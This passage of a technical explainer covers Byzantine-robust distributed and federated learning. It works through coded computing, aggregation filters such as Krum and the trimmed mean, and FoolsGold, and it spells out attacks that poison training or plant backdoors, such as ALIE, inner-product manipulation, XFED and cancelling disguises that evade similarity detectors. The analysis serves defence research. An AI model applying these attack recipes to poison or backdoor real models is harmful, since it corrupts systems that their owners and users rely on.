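With more than (*K* − *k*)/2 coordinated errors, the server can't guarantee a correct answer from the reports alone. List decoding keeps every candidate that matches enough reports. In the line example, the server would keep both 10 + 2*x* and 25 − 3*x*. If it then multiplied A by *v* itself, it would get 10 and could discard 25 − 3*x*.

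That multiplication is as much work as one worker did. *List-Decodable Coded Computing* (Soleymani, Ali and colleagues, 2021) reduces the server's share by splitting the job into many more blocks. Each worker computes *m* points on one long polynomial instead of a single point. A corrupted worker may falsify all *m* of its points, but the server can compute a point with only 1/*m* of a worker's work.

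The decoder treats each worker's points as one bundle. It succeeds if the share of corrupted workers is at most

(*s*/(*s* + 1)) × (1 − *mR*/(*m* − *s* + 1)),

where *R* is the recovery threshold as a share of the workers, and *s* is a whole number between 1 and *m* that the server chooses. For *m* = *s* = 1, this is (1 − *R*)/2, the usual limit against a coalition. If *s* is large and *m* is much larger still, it approaches 1 − *R*, which is twice as high.

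There may be far too many candidates to list, but they all belong to a family with at most *s* − 1 free parameters. The server needs only *s* − 1 correct points of its own to determine these parameters and thus the true polynomial.

For the earlier example of 12 workers and *R* = 1/3, the formula with *m* = 200 and *s* = 9 gives 0.5875, or just over seven workers. The server can recover the exact answer with up to seven corrupted workers instead of four, whatever they send. It has to compute at most eight points itself, which is 4% of one worker's load. The earlier requirement of an honest majority doesn't apply here because it assumes that the server relies only on the workers' reports.

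The server can choose its points after it receives the reports, which guarantees a unique answer but adds a delay. It can also pick them at random and compute them while the workers are busy. Random points have a small chance of failing to determine a unique answer, but the server can tell when this happens.

The advantage also holds in larger clusters. In an example with 1,000 workers, ordinary Lagrange coding withstands 299 corrupted workers, and the new scheme withstands almost twice as many. With 100 points per worker, the server's computation is less than 5% of one worker's load.

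These percentages exclude the computation needed for decoding, which can be much larger. The number of operations grows with the square of the total number of points, and the server must repeat the decoding for every entry of the result. With 12 workers and 200 points each, this takes on the order of 2,400², or about 5.8 million, operations per entry. The scheme therefore suits tasks that take a lot of computation but produce a small result, not gradients with millions of entries. It also uses exact arithmetic on whole numbers, so the server must first convert real-valued data. Collaborative decoding takes far less computation but reaches the higher limit only if the errors are random.

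### Liars who want the server to accept their answers

Other work assumes instead that attackers have a reason to get their results accepted. On some decentralised platforms, workers earn a reward only if the server accepts their results, so a worker that lies too much loses both the reward and its influence on the outcome. *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2024) analyses this situation for two workers, one of them corrupted, where a vote cannot settle a disagreement.

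In this model, honest reports differ from the true value by a random error of at most *Δ*. The server accepts a set of reports if the gap between the highest and the lowest is at most *ηΔ*, and takes the midpoint of those two as its estimate. Two honest reports can be 2*Δ* apart, so *η* is at least 2. The server announces *η* first, and the attacker then chooses the errors that serve it best. With a higher *η*, the server rejects fewer rounds but accepts larger errors from the attacker.

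A tutorial with the same title, *Game of Coding* (Akbari Nodehi, Cadambe and Maddah-Ali, 2026), works through an example with one honest worker and *Δ* = 1. The server's score is 25 times the probability of acceptance minus the mean squared error of the accepted estimates. With the strict threshold of 2 and the attacker's best response to it, the server accepts in 37% of rounds, with a mean squared error of 2.10 and a score of 7.15. The best threshold is 6.75, which raises acceptance to 80.7%, the error to 10.07 and the score to about 10.1.

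Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the server prefers a bad answer to no answer. A mean squared error of 10.07 corresponds to a typical error of about 3.2, over three times the largest honest error. In another of the tutorial's examples, with different scores for both sides, the best threshold is 3.75 and the server accepts only 21% of rounds.

The damage depends on the number of honest workers but not on the number of corrupted ones, because the server uses only the highest and lowest reports. One corrupted worker can therefore do as much harm as a large coalition. This result assumes that the attacker wants the round to be accepted. A single saboteur who doesn't care about the reward can block every round by sending an absurd value each time.

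Akbari Nodehi and Maddah-Ali (2026), in *Game of Coding under Computation-Dependent Adversarial Noise*, extend the analysis to vectors and any number of workers. They assume the corrupted workers know the exact true value, coordinate freely and can adapt their errors to that value. The paper proves that adapting gains the corrupted workers nothing. If the true value rises by 10, all the reports rise by 10 too, so neither the gap between them nor the error of the midpoint changes. The corrupted workers can get the same results by drawing their errors from one fixed distribution.

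The proof requires that the coalition can't see the honest workers' random errors. In the tutorial's example, with the threshold kept at 6.75, a dishonest worker that could see the honest report and its error could always report a value exactly 6.75 away from the honest one, on the side that increases the midpoint's error. The server would then accept every round, and the mean squared error would be about 15 instead of 10.

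## Statistical filters and attackers who pool what they know

Votes and codes work only when the workers' answers are related in a known way. In most distributed training they aren't, because each worker has its own file (*r* = 1). In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model on private data, the server never holds the data, so it can't give two workers the same file. When workers have different files, their honest gradients differ, and the server can judge each gradient only by its distance from the others.

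### Three filters

Suppose seven workers each return one number. The five honest ones send 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, which average 5. The other two fail independently and send −40 and 900.

The coordinate-wise median handles each entry of the gradient separately. The server sorts the *K* values and takes the middle one, which is 5.

The trimmed mean also works entry by entry. The server drops the *q* largest and *q* smallest values and averages the remaining *K* − 2*q*. Here it keeps 4, 5 and 6, and again gets 5. Bulyan's second stage is a variant of this rule.

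Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole vectors. For each gradient, the server adds up the squared distances to the *K* − *q* − 2 nearest others, then picks the gradient with the lowest total. With seven workers, two of them corrupted, it counts three neighbours. The values 4, 5 and 6 each score 1 + 1 + 4 = 6, while −40 scores 5,810. When the server added up the distances to all workers, a far-off value could help an accomplice win. Krum prevents this by counting only near neighbours.

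Large independent errors are easy to discard because they lie far from the honest values and usually far from one another. They also tend to fall on both sides of the honest values. If both faulty workers happened to send very low numbers, the median and the trimmed mean would drop from 5 to 4, but Krum would still pick 4, 5 or 6.

Two colluders can do better against Krum by sending 3 each. Three workers now report 3, so Krum gives that value a score of 0 + 0 + 1 = 1 and selects it. Identical vectors lower each other's scores under Krum, even though they might look suspicious.

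### A bound on the error, and no names

None of these rules identifies a corrupted worker. Krum discards all but one gradient in every round, and most of the discarded ones are honest. What the rules guarantee is a limit on the error. Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025), in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*, use a standard form of this guarantee. Whichever *q* workers are corrupted, and whatever they send,

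(distance from the server's result to the honest mean)² ≤ *κ* × (average squared distance of the honest gradients from their mean).

The number *κ* depends on the rule. The proven values are 4((*K* − *q*)/(*K* − 2*q*))² for the median, 6(*K* − *q*)/(*K* − 2*q*) for Krum and 6*q*(*K* − *q*)/(*K* − 2*q*)² for the trimmed mean. With four of 16 workers corrupted, these values are 9, 9 and 4.5. No rule can have a *κ* below *q*/(*K* − 2*q*), which is 0.5 here. These are worst-case limits, and the error they allow scales with the spread of the honest workers' gradients.

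The server doesn't know *q*, so it also has to assume a value, *a*. If *a* is too low, the guarantee can disappear. For example, if four workers send huge values on the same side, a trimmed mean that drops three values from each end still includes one of them in the average. If *a* is too high, the guarantee holds but weakens. The best possible *κ* is then proportional to *a*/(*K* − *q* − *a*). With four corrupted workers out of 16, this ratio rises from 0.5 to 1.4 as *a* goes from 4 to 7.

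Chen, Zhang and Huang tested this on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, a ResNet-20 network and a trimmed mean. The corrupted workers sent random noise. The table shows the accuracy in percent when all workers had similar data and when the data were very uneven, with some workers holding mostly a few of the ten classes.

| Assumed number | None corrupted, similar data | None corrupted, uneven data | Four corrupted, similar data | Four corrupted, uneven data |
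|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.2 | 65.6 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 3 | 78.3 | 51.9 | 25.7 | 11.5 |
| 4 | 77.9 | 48.5 | 75.8 | 54.6 |
| 7 | 77.9 | 43.4 | 74.0 | 43.7 |

When workers had similar data, performance fell by 50 points if the assumed number of corrupted workers was one too low, but by less than two points if it was three too high, so overestimating makes sense in that case. When workers' data differ, overestimating hurts performance substantially even if no worker is corrupted, because the server discards honest workers' unusual but useful gradients.

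The corrupted workers in this test did not coordinate. If each noise value is equally likely to be far above or far below the honest ones, trimming the three highest and three lowest values fails only when all four noise values fall on the same side, which happens in one entry out of eight. Those failures were enough to ruin the model. Colluding workers could put all four values on the same side in every entry.

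### How far a coalition can shift

ALIE, the attack by Baruch and colleagues, stays within the spread the guarantee allows. The colluders compute honest gradients on their own data and pool them to calculate the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of each entry of the gradient. They all send *μ* + *zσ* for that entry, or *μ* − *zσ* to push the other way. A larger *z* does more harm but makes the false value easier to filter out.

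To choose *z*, the colluders try to make their value the median. This requires a majority of all workers, or ⌊*K*/2 + 1⌋, to send that value or one further out (the brackets mean rounding down). The coalition supplies *q* of them, so it needs

*s* = ⌊*K*/2 + 1⌋ − *q*

honest workers whose gradients happen to lie further out still. There are *K* − *q* honest workers. If their values follow a normal distribution, and Φ(*z*) is the share of it below *z* standard deviations, the colluders should choose *z* so that

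Φ(*z*) = (*K* − *q* − *s*)/(*K* − *q*).

With *K* = 50 and *q* = 24, a majority is 26, so *s* = 26 − 24 = 2. The right-hand side is 24/26, or 0.923, which corresponds to *z* ≈ 1.43 in the standard normal distribution. On average, two of the 26 honest workers then lie beyond the false value.

The first version of the paper by Baruch and colleagues divides by all 50 workers instead, which gives 48/50 = 0.96 and *z* = 1.75. A peer reviewer suggested counting only honest workers, which fits the aim better. The chance that at least two honest workers lie further out is about 28% at *z* = 1.75, compared with 60% at *z* = 1.43.

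The shift shrinks quickly as the coalition gets smaller. With 12 corrupted workers out of 51, the coalition needs 14 of the 39 honest workers to form a majority, and *z* falls to 0.36.

Krum is vulnerable for a different reason. Suppose a gradient has *d* entries, each with variance *σ*². The squared distance between two honest gradients is about 2*dσ*², because both contain random noise. The false vector has almost no noise, so its squared distance from an honest gradient is only about (1 + *z*²)*dσ*². At *z* = 1 the two distances are equal, but the colluding workers also send identical copies of the false vector, at distance zero from each other, so Krum selects it.

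This calculation also shows how much the colluders gain by pooling their data. If a worker knows only its own gradient and shifts it by *z* standard deviations, the result still contains that worker's noise. Its squared distance from each honest gradient is about (2 + *z*²)*dσ*², which is larger than the squared distance between honest gradients. If 12 workers average their gradients before applying the shift, the noise variance falls to a twelfth and the squared distance is (1 + 1/12 + *z*²)*dσ*². Once they have the estimate, one worker can send the false vector alone, since Krum selects only one vector.

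### What the attack did in 2019

Baruch and colleagues tested ALIE with 51 workers and small networks. Their CIFAR-10 model reached only 59.6% accuracy without an attack. With a fifth of the workers corrupted and *z* = 1, accuracy dropped by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, 45% under the trimmed mean and 28% under a plain average. These must be relative drops, because accuracy started below 66%, so Krum's accuracy fell to about 20%. That is close to the 20.9% they measured when every worker shifted its values by one standard deviation, so Krum probably selected the false vector in nearly every round.

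The shifts in these tests exceeded the formula's limit for a coalition of this size, so the colluders couldn't have controlled the median. The trimmed mean also averaged their value with many honest ones, which weakened the attack. Bulyan did worse because its first stage discards enough honest gradients to raise the coalition's share to nearly half.

Plain averaging did best because the attack moved the average only slightly. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 24% of the workers shifted their values by 1.5 standard deviations, which moved the average by only 0.36 standard deviations. But a single huge value can ruin a plain average, so a coalition that doesn't know the server's rule can have one member send such a value while the rest follow ALIE.

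A much smaller shift, *z* = 0.2, was enough to plant a backdoor, meant to make the model give an answer of the attacker's choice when an image had a bright square in the corner. On CIFAR-10, the model gave that answer for 81% of marked images under the trimmed mean and 95% under Krum. Its accuracy on ordinary images fell only to 55.6% and 52.5%, respectively, a loss that someone training a new model might not notice.

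Baruch and colleagues report in their published abstract that their attack, ALIE, could halve accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with fewer than 25% of workers. These are historical results on networks that were weak even then. One peer reviewer objected that the paper had mainly shown that defences fail outside their own assumptions, because honest gradients vary too much for robust statistics to work. Another pointed out that the paper hadn't considered DRACO. ALIE should fail against DRACO because honest workers return identical gradients for the same file, leaving no variation to disguise a false one.

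### Close to the truth but pointing backwards

Late in training the true gradient is short, so the server's result can lie within the permitted distance of it and still point the wrong way. *Fall of Empires* (Xie, Koyejo and Gupta, 2019) bases an attack on this. It measures agreement in direction by the inner product of the two vectors, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. If the inner product is negative, an update using the server's result tends to increase the model's error.

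In an attack called inner-product manipulation, the colluders all send the mean of the honest workers' gradients multiplied by −*ε*. The best *ε* for the colluders depends on the server's aggregation rule.

Colluders can defeat the median by sending large values. If three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, their mean is 0.1. Two colluders that send −4 and −2 move the median to −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Xie and colleagues proved that with *K* = 2*q* + 1 workers, *q* colluders can reverse the median's average direction if every entry of the true gradient is smaller than *σ*/√*q*. With 12 corrupted workers out of 25, this threshold is 0.29*σ*. As training approaches its goal, the true gradient shrinks while the scatter *σ* remains, so the condition is eventually met.

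Colluders can defeat Krum by sending identical false values close to the honest ones. Suppose six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.22, and three colluders each send −0.1. Krum scores each value by the sum of its squared distances to its four nearest neighbours and picks the value with the lowest score. Each −0.1 scores only 0.024, because its distance to the other two is zero. The best honest score is 0.030, so the server picks −0.1. If the other two corrupted workers had instead failed independently and sent far-off numbers, −0.1 would have scored 0.21, and Krum would have picked the honest 0.02, with a score of 0.087.

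The researchers confirmed both weaknesses on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and an omniscient adversary. They corrupted 12 workers against the median and 11 against Krum, close to the most that either rule allows. The median failed for positive *ε*, and training stalled even when the colluders sent only zeros. Krum failed at *ε* = 0.1 and *ε* = 1 but withstood large values. Blanchard and colleagues had missed this weakness because they tested Krum only against large reversed gradients, which it discards.

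*Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) shows that ALIE and inner-product manipulation have the same structure. In both attacks, every colluder sends an estimate of the true gradient plus a multiple of one agreed vector. That vector is minus the standard deviation in ALIE and minus the estimated gradient in inner-product manipulation. With a multiple of 1.1, colluders using inner-product manipulation send −0.1 times the estimated gradient.

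### Small shifts over many rounds

These filters treat each round separately, so a coalition can repeat a small shift indefinitely, such as the constant shift of 0.1 in the first section's example, where the scatter among honest workers was 1.

Karimireddy and colleagues, in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, respond with two changes. The simpler one is worker momentum. Each worker sends a running average of its gradients instead of the latest one:

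new message = *β* × previous message + (1 − *β*) × new gradient,

where *β* is a number below 1. If the true gradient changes slowly, averaging reduces the honest scatter by a factor of √((1 − *β*)/(1 + *β*)). With *β* = 0.9, the scatter falls from 1 to 0.23. The lean of 0.1 used to be a tenth of the scatter and is now 44% of it. With *β* = 0.99, it is 1.4 times the scatter and hard to hide. An ALIE shift of 1.43 standard deviations also shrinks, from 1.43 to 0.33 in absolute terms. The drawback is that old gradients describe an earlier version of the model, so a very high *β* makes the messages out of date.

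The averaging has to happen before the server filters the gradients. If the server applies momentum only to the combined result, the colluders have already used the full scatter of the gradients to get past the filter.

The other change is centred clipping, which uses the previous round's combined momentum as a reference point. The server subtracts this reference point from each new message, shortens any difference longer than a limit *τ*, then averages the differences and adds the result to the reference point. However extreme their messages are, *q* corrupted workers can contribute at most *qτ*/*K* to that step.

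Karimireddy and colleagues describe their method as the first with a proof for standard stochastic training. It also did well in tests against ALIE and inner-product manipulation, but those attacks were not designed to defeat clipping. *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) redesigned both attacks to get past it. The resulting attack exploits the momentum that the server broadcasts. This history helps the server, but colluders can also use it to locate the server's reference point.

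### Do attackers need to talk to each other?

All of this assumes that corrupted workers can exchange data and agree on a vector. *XFED* (Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan, 2026) argues that this is unrealistic in federated learning. Earlier attacks typically need about 20% of the workers. With a million phones, an attacker would have to control 200,000 devices and keep them in contact through a command server. Firewalls may detect that server, and losing it would end the attack. Phones also join and leave unpredictably. If the workers are hospitals or companies, the attacker would have to breach several guarded networks and then send messages between them unnoticed.

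Mouri and colleagues propose an attack without such messages. Malware infects each device and then works alone, using only the device's own data and the models the server has broadcast. In each round it trains an honest local model *φ* and then sends

*φ* − *μ* × *φ*/‖*φ*‖,

where ‖*φ*‖ is the length of *φ* and *μ* is the size of the shift. To set *μ*, the malware looks at how much the global model changed in each of the last few rounds. For every parameter it takes the median change plus four times the typical deviation from that median, and *μ* is the length of the resulting vector. The idea is that changes in the global model reveal roughly how much honest models differ, which ALIE's colluders learn by pooling their gradients.

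The size of the shift strongly affects how much damage the attack does. With a multiplier of 4, XFED lowered accuracy on MNIST by 81 points against SignGuard, a filter that groups updates by their shares of positive and negative entries. A multiplier of 0 lowered it by 24 points, and a multiplier of 100 by only 5, presumably because the filter detected the attack.

The next table compares the accuracy lost, in percentage points, under XFED and under the most harmful of four colluding attacks, one of which is ALIE. A fifth of the workers are corrupted. Multi-Krum averages several of the gradients with the best Krum scores. Clipped Clustering shortens long updates, splits them into two clusters and averages the larger one.

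| Server's rule | MNIST, XFED | MNIST, best colluding attack | CIFAR-10, XFED | CIFAR-10, best colluding attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 12.2 | 14.3 | 26.1 | 34.6 |
| Trimmed mean | 15.2 | 21.3 | 51.2 | 52.4 |
| Multi-Krum | 12.5 | 11.9 | 21.9 | 22.4 |
| Clipped Clustering | 80.1 | 23.6 | 63.2 | 20.1 |
| SignGuard | 81.2 | 25.2 | 28.4 | 16.9 |

Mouri and colleagues say that XFED outperforms existing attacks in almost all cases, but the results are mixed against the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. The colluding attack that most clearly beats XFED against these rules was designed for the specific rule, and its attackers know which one the server uses. XFED's large leads over other attacks come against filters that cluster the updates. Colluders that send identical vectors may form a tight cluster that such a filter can easily drop, whereas XFED's updates keep each device's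 natural variation. Coordination can therefore be a disadvantage if it makes the colluders' updates too similar.

These results don't directly measure how much coordination helps the attackers, because the attacks differ in direction, size and knowledge as well as in communication. The paper also includes no version of XFED in which the devices pool their updates.

XFED's devices are also less independent than the name "non-collusive" implies. They run the same code and receive the same global models, so devices that have been present for the same rounds all calculate the same *μ*. Their directions nearly match too because, by the paper's definitions, *φ* is the whole local model, which is mostly the shared global model plus a small local change. Every device therefore adds almost the same vector, which shrinks the model's parameters towards zero. The paper's definition of collusion doesn't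 count shared code or previously received models, and the researchers acknowledge that the malware keeps the attackers aligned. The malware's author coordinates the attack in advance, and the devices carry it out using the server's broadcasts. XFED therefore shows that attackers don't need to exchange messages during training, but it doesn't show that unrelated faults would do as much harm.

The argument that collusion is impractical is also stronger for phones than for organisations. Most of the XFED experiments simulate 30 to 200 workers that all take part in every round, as a group of hospitals would. The attack doesn't require compromised workers to exchange messages, but an attacker would still have to break into a fifth of those guarded networks. In a single data centre, by contrast, an intruder who controls several machines may be able to coordinate them quite easily.

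The most consistent defence in these tests was FLTrust, in which the server computes a gradient on a small, clean dataset of its own and gives more weight to updates that point the same way. With 100 examples, FLTrust held XFED's damage to 7 points on MNIST and 9 on Purchase, a dataset of customer transactions. The examples have to be representative. When 90% of them came from one class, accuracy on Purchase fell from 74% to 60% even without an attack, and XFED's damage rose to 17 points.

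## FoolsGold: finding attackers by their similarity

In FoolsGold, the server gives less weight to workers whose updates point in nearly the same direction, because it treats close agreement as a sign of collusion. Krum does the opposite and favours gradients that lie close together.

FoolsGold is meant for Sybil attacks, in which one attacker joins a system under many false identities, or Sybils. This is a particular risk in federated learning, where a server may accept any device that registers. Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018), in *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, showed how few Sybils an attacker may need. They trained a digit classifier on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding the images of one digit. The Sybils held images of 1s labelled as 7s. The finished model read 35.9% of 1s as 7s with one Sybil and 96.2% with two. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell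 only from 90.2% without an attack to 88.8% with two Sybils. Honest workers outnumbered the Sybils ten to two, but only one honest worker held any 1s.

FoolsGold assumes that honest workers send different updates because their data differs, while Sybils send similar ones because they share a goal. A server can't tell from reports alone which of two equal groups is lying. To the extent that this assumption holds, the server can use similarity to identify the attackers, even without an honest majority.

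### From updates to weights

The server keeps a running sum of the updates from each worker, so that random scatter partly cancels and the worker's overall direction remains.

Next, the server calculates the cosine similarity of every pair of sums, which is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 if the sums point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Length doesn't affect the similarity, so Sybils can't hide by scaling their updates. Let *v*ᵢ be worker *i*'s highest similarity to any other worker.

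An honest worker may resemble the Sybils slightly by chance, so the server then applies a correction, which Fung and colleagues call pardoning. If worker *j* has a higher *v* than worker *i*, the server multiplies *i*'s similarity to *j* by *v*ᵢ/*v*ⱼ. This lowers the similarity score of a worker that only partly resembles a Sybil, but not the scores of two Sybils that match each other.

The server subtracts each worker's highest corrected similarity from 1 to get *α*, and divides every *α* by the largest one, so that at least one worker keeps its full weight. The final weight is

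*κ* × (ln(*α*/(1 − *α*)) + 0.5),

cut off at 0 and 1. The experiments used *κ* = 1. If the largest *α* was already 1, a corrected similarity above about 0.62 then gives a weight of 0, and one below about 0.38 gives a weight of 1. The cut-off at 0 is important because hundreds of Sybils with a small weight each could still control the model.

Suppose a model has three parameters and five workers send the following updates in the first round.

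| Worker | Update | Highest similarity | After correction | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, honest | (10, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| B, honest | (0, 0, −10) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C, honest | (0, 10, 0) | 0.60 | 0.36 | 1 |
| D, Sybil | (0, 6, 8) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |
| E, Sybil | (0, 8, 15) | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 |

The inner product of D and E is 6 × 8 + 8 × 15 = 168, and their lengths are 10 and 17, so their similarity is 168/170, or 0.99. The correction multiplies C's similarity to D, which is 0.6, by 0.6/0.99. Without the correction, C's weight would be 0.09. If the server added up the five updates without weights, the third parameter would rise by 13, although the only honest update that changes this parameter lowers it. With the weights, it falls by 10.

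### The experiments of 2018 and 2020

Fung and colleagues tested FoolsGold on MNIST, photographs of faces, network traffic records and Amazon reviews, with 10 to 50 honest workers. In most tests it stopped the attack and kept the model accurate, including one with 990 Sybils and ten honest workers. Without the logarithm step, the attack by 990 Sybils succeeded.

They also compared it with Multi-Krum on MNIST, with up to nine Sybils. Multi-Krum failed once Sybils made up more than a third of the workers, even though the researchers had given it the number of Sybils. The honest workers held different digits, so their updates were spread out while the Sybils' updates were tightly clustered, and Multi-Krum discarded honest updates as a result. FoolsGold withstood all nine Sybils. In a later version of the paper, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), the median and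 the trimmed mean also failed as the number of Sybils grew.

Most of these tests suited FoolsGold, because each class of data belonged to a single honest worker. The researchers then varied how much the workers' data overlapped, and five Sybils still succeeded on at most about 1% of the targeted images. Mixing correctly labelled data into the Sybils' datasets didn't help them either. But most of the models had a single layer, and the main tests compared only the current round's updates. In a separate test, FoolsGold needed running sums when the Sybils' updates were very noisy.

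Later studies confirmed that FoolsGold works against attackers who send similar updates. *Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) found it much more resistant to Sybils than plain averaging on CIFAR-10, but noted that comparing every pair of updates takes a lot of computation as the number of workers grows. A million phones would make about 500 billion pairs. In *BAGEL* (2023), FoolsGold kept an attack's success low when the malicious workers sent similar updates, but attackers whose updates differed avoided the penalty.

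### Attackers without a twin

Fung and colleagues found that FoolsGold did worst against a single malicious worker, which has no accomplice to resemble, and that it sometimes penalised an honest worker instead. In one MNIST test, a lone attacker failed to plant its backdoor, but overall accuracy still fell below 80% because the model recognised 7s poorly. *More is Better (Mostly)* (2022), which tested backdoors in networks that classify graphs, suggests that a lone attacker may receive more weight than the honest workers because its update is so unusual.

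The same gap applies to independent faults. If two damaged chips return unrelated wrong vectors, the vectors have a similarity near zero, so the server gives both full weight, however long they are. FoolsGold can detect collusion but offers no protection against independent faults, whereas most defences in the earlier sections handle independent faults more easily than collusion.

Fung and colleagues therefore suggest pairing FoolsGold with a filter for small numbers of attackers. In their test, FoolsGold and Multi-Krum together stopped five Sybils and a separate attacker, which neither could do alone. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, doubt that such a pairing is enough. A single attacker among 20 workers got past Krum by keeping its update just close enough to the honest ones, and its backdoor succeeded 97% of the time. They argue that adding FoolsGold would change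 nothing because there is only one attacker, but they didn't test the combination.

### Honest workers with similar data

Honest workers can also look like Sybils. Suppose each honest update has a shared part of length 1 and random noise of length 3. In one round, two such updates have a similarity of about 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1. If the shared part keeps its direction, its sum over *T* rounds has length *T*, while the summed noise has a length of only about 3√*T*. The similarity of the running sums is then *T*/(*T* + 9), which is 0.53 after 10 rounds and 0.92 after 100.

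This does no harm if all the workers are equally similar, because dividing by the largest *α* restores their full weight. But if one worker sends an unrelated update, its *α* is 1, so the division no longer raises the *α* of the others. By the published formula, every honest worker with a similarity of 0.92 then gets a weight of 0, and the worker with the unrelated update controls the model alone. That worker could be an honest hospital with unusual patients or an attacker who knows the rule. The overlap tests of Fung and colleagues would not have revealed this problem, since they used five matching Sybils and no running sums.

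An attacker could also frame an honest worker by copying its update. *SoK* (2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, describes a mimic attack, in which colluders copy one honest worker's update to give it too much influence. Under FoolsGold, copying would instead remove that worker's influence, because the original and the copy have a similarity of 1 and both lose their weight. If the victim were the only worker with images of the digit 1, the model would stop learning about that digit. Fung and colleagues rule this out by assuming that workers can't see each other's updates.

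### Differences that cancel

Colluders can keep their common goal and still send different vectors. Suppose two of them both want to add (0, 4) to a model with two parameters. Sent openly, the vectors have a similarity of 1. Instead, one adds a disguise of (8, 0) and the other subtracts it:

(0, 4) + (8, 0) = (8, 4)

(0, 4) − (8, 0) = (−8, 4)

Their similarity is (−64 + 16)/80 = −0.6, so they don't appear to be colluding. But the vectors still add up to (0, 8), as they would have without the disguise.

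Fung and colleagues proposed this attack on their own defence. Their remedy is to compare only the parameters that strongly affect the model's output. In MNIST images, for example, the black margins carry no information, so colluders can put the disguise in the parameters for those pixels without weakening the attack. If the first parameter in the earlier example has little effect on the output, the server ignores it, compares 4 with 4 and finds a similarity of 1. In the experiment, the disguise worked when the server compared all parameters and failed when it compared only the most important ones, fewer than 10% of the total. At 1%, honest workers also began to look alike and accuracy fell.

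This remedy works only if the colluders keep the disguise out of the important parameters. They don't have to, because the disguise cancels wherever they put it. But if they put it in the important parameters, they depend on the server giving both of them the same weight. If the server drops one colluder, the other's disguise goes into the model in full and can outweigh the attack.

Running sums help if the colluders change their disguise each round. If they randomly swap the plus and minus signs every time, the shared part of their sums grows faster than the disguise. Their similarity after *T* rounds is then typically about (*T* − 4)/(*T* + 4), which passes 0.62 after roughly 17 rounds. If they keep the same signs in every round, it stays at −0.6. Such a negative similarity round after round is also suspicious, but FoolsGold checks only for high similarities.

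### The price of a disguise

Colluders who send identical updates can win a vote or, as in ALIE, get shifted vectors past Krum, but those updates have the highest possible similarity under FoolsGold. To avoid this, colluders have to coordinate how their updates differ, and they may also have to attack less often.

Fung and colleagues estimated how many Sybils an attacker would need to evade FoolsGold. They used two Sybils on MNIST that tracked their own similarity and sent harmful updates only while it was below a set limit. When the limit was above 0.27, the server always detected them. With a limit of 0.01 they escaped, but attacked so rarely that an attacker would have needed at least ten Sybils for every honest worker holding the targeted class. Under plain averaging, two were enough. An attacker who can register any number of false identities can meet this requirement, and the researchers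 acknowledge that enough Sybils could defeat their defence. The fivefold increase is a bigger obstacle for an attacker who has to break into real machines.

Newer detectors seem to hinder a well-informed attacker less. Fenaux and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the defence and of every honest update, and trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 20 workers. Without a defence, one malicious worker planted a backdoor that worked 99.6% of the time. Against FLAME, which clusters updates by cosine similarity, then shortens them and adds noise, the attacker needed two malicious workers for a success rate of 56% and eight for 98%. Multi-Metrics, which combines cosine similarity with two measures of distance, resisted the attack until there were four malicious workers, who achieved 99%. Both defences look for updates that differ from the majority, not for updates that resemble each other,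 so the colluders had to resemble honest workers more than they had to differ from one another.

Fenaux and colleagues added a second step after detection, in which the server briefly retrains the combined model on a small set of clean data. An update that resembled the honest ones closely enough to pass the detector left only a weak backdoor, which the retraining removed. The best three versions of this defence worked in every setting they tested. The server needs its own clean data, about 2,000 images in the main case, which is slightly less than one worker held.

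*FedSurrogate* (2026) reports that a server can also detect colluders by adding up small signs of suspicion over many rounds. This worked even when a fifth of the workers were malicious, knew the defence and trained their updates to point in the same direction as honest ones. The defence did worse on CIFAR-10 against a different attack, which changed only a few layers of the network, and the false-positive rate rose to 16.4%.

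Other results favour the attackers. In *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (2025), malicious workers imitated honest ones well enough to stay above a similarity detector's moving threshold for all twenty rounds, and the attack succeeded 60% of the time. *A Client-level Assessment of Collaborative Backdoor Poisoning in Non-IID Federated Learning* (2025) found that coordinated attackers could pass statistical tests and clustering defences when honest workers' data were diverse. *Secure-CHG* (2026) argues that cosine similarity becomes uninformative late in training, when honest updates shrink to little more than noise.

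How easily colluders can disguise themselves therefore depends on how much honest workers differ. FoolsGold needs diverse honest updates so that matching ones stand out, but the same diversity makes it easier for colluders to vary their updates without attracting attention. Privacy measures can make this easier still, because honest workers then add random noise to their updates. In *Your Privacy My Cloak*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such noise to hide differences that cancel out, and reached an average backdoor success rate of 90.3% against six defences, none of which was FoolsGold.

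## Spot checks and audits, from volunteer computing to open training

Volunteer computing projects had to deal with untrusted workers years before the training schemes described so far. In these projects, people lend the idle time of their home computers to a shared computation. SETI@home used hundreds of thousands of machines to search radio telescope data for signs of extraterrestrial intelligence. BOINC, a platform for such projects, combined more than 400,000 computers in 2007. Anyone can join, so the server has little control over who returns results. Some home computers return wrong results, for instance because their owners run them faster than the manufacturer intended. Some volunteers also fake results, to earn credit for work they haven't done or to ruin the project.

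BOINC's main protection is to send the same task to several volunteers, typically two or three, and accept an answer once enough of their results match.

### How likely a false match is

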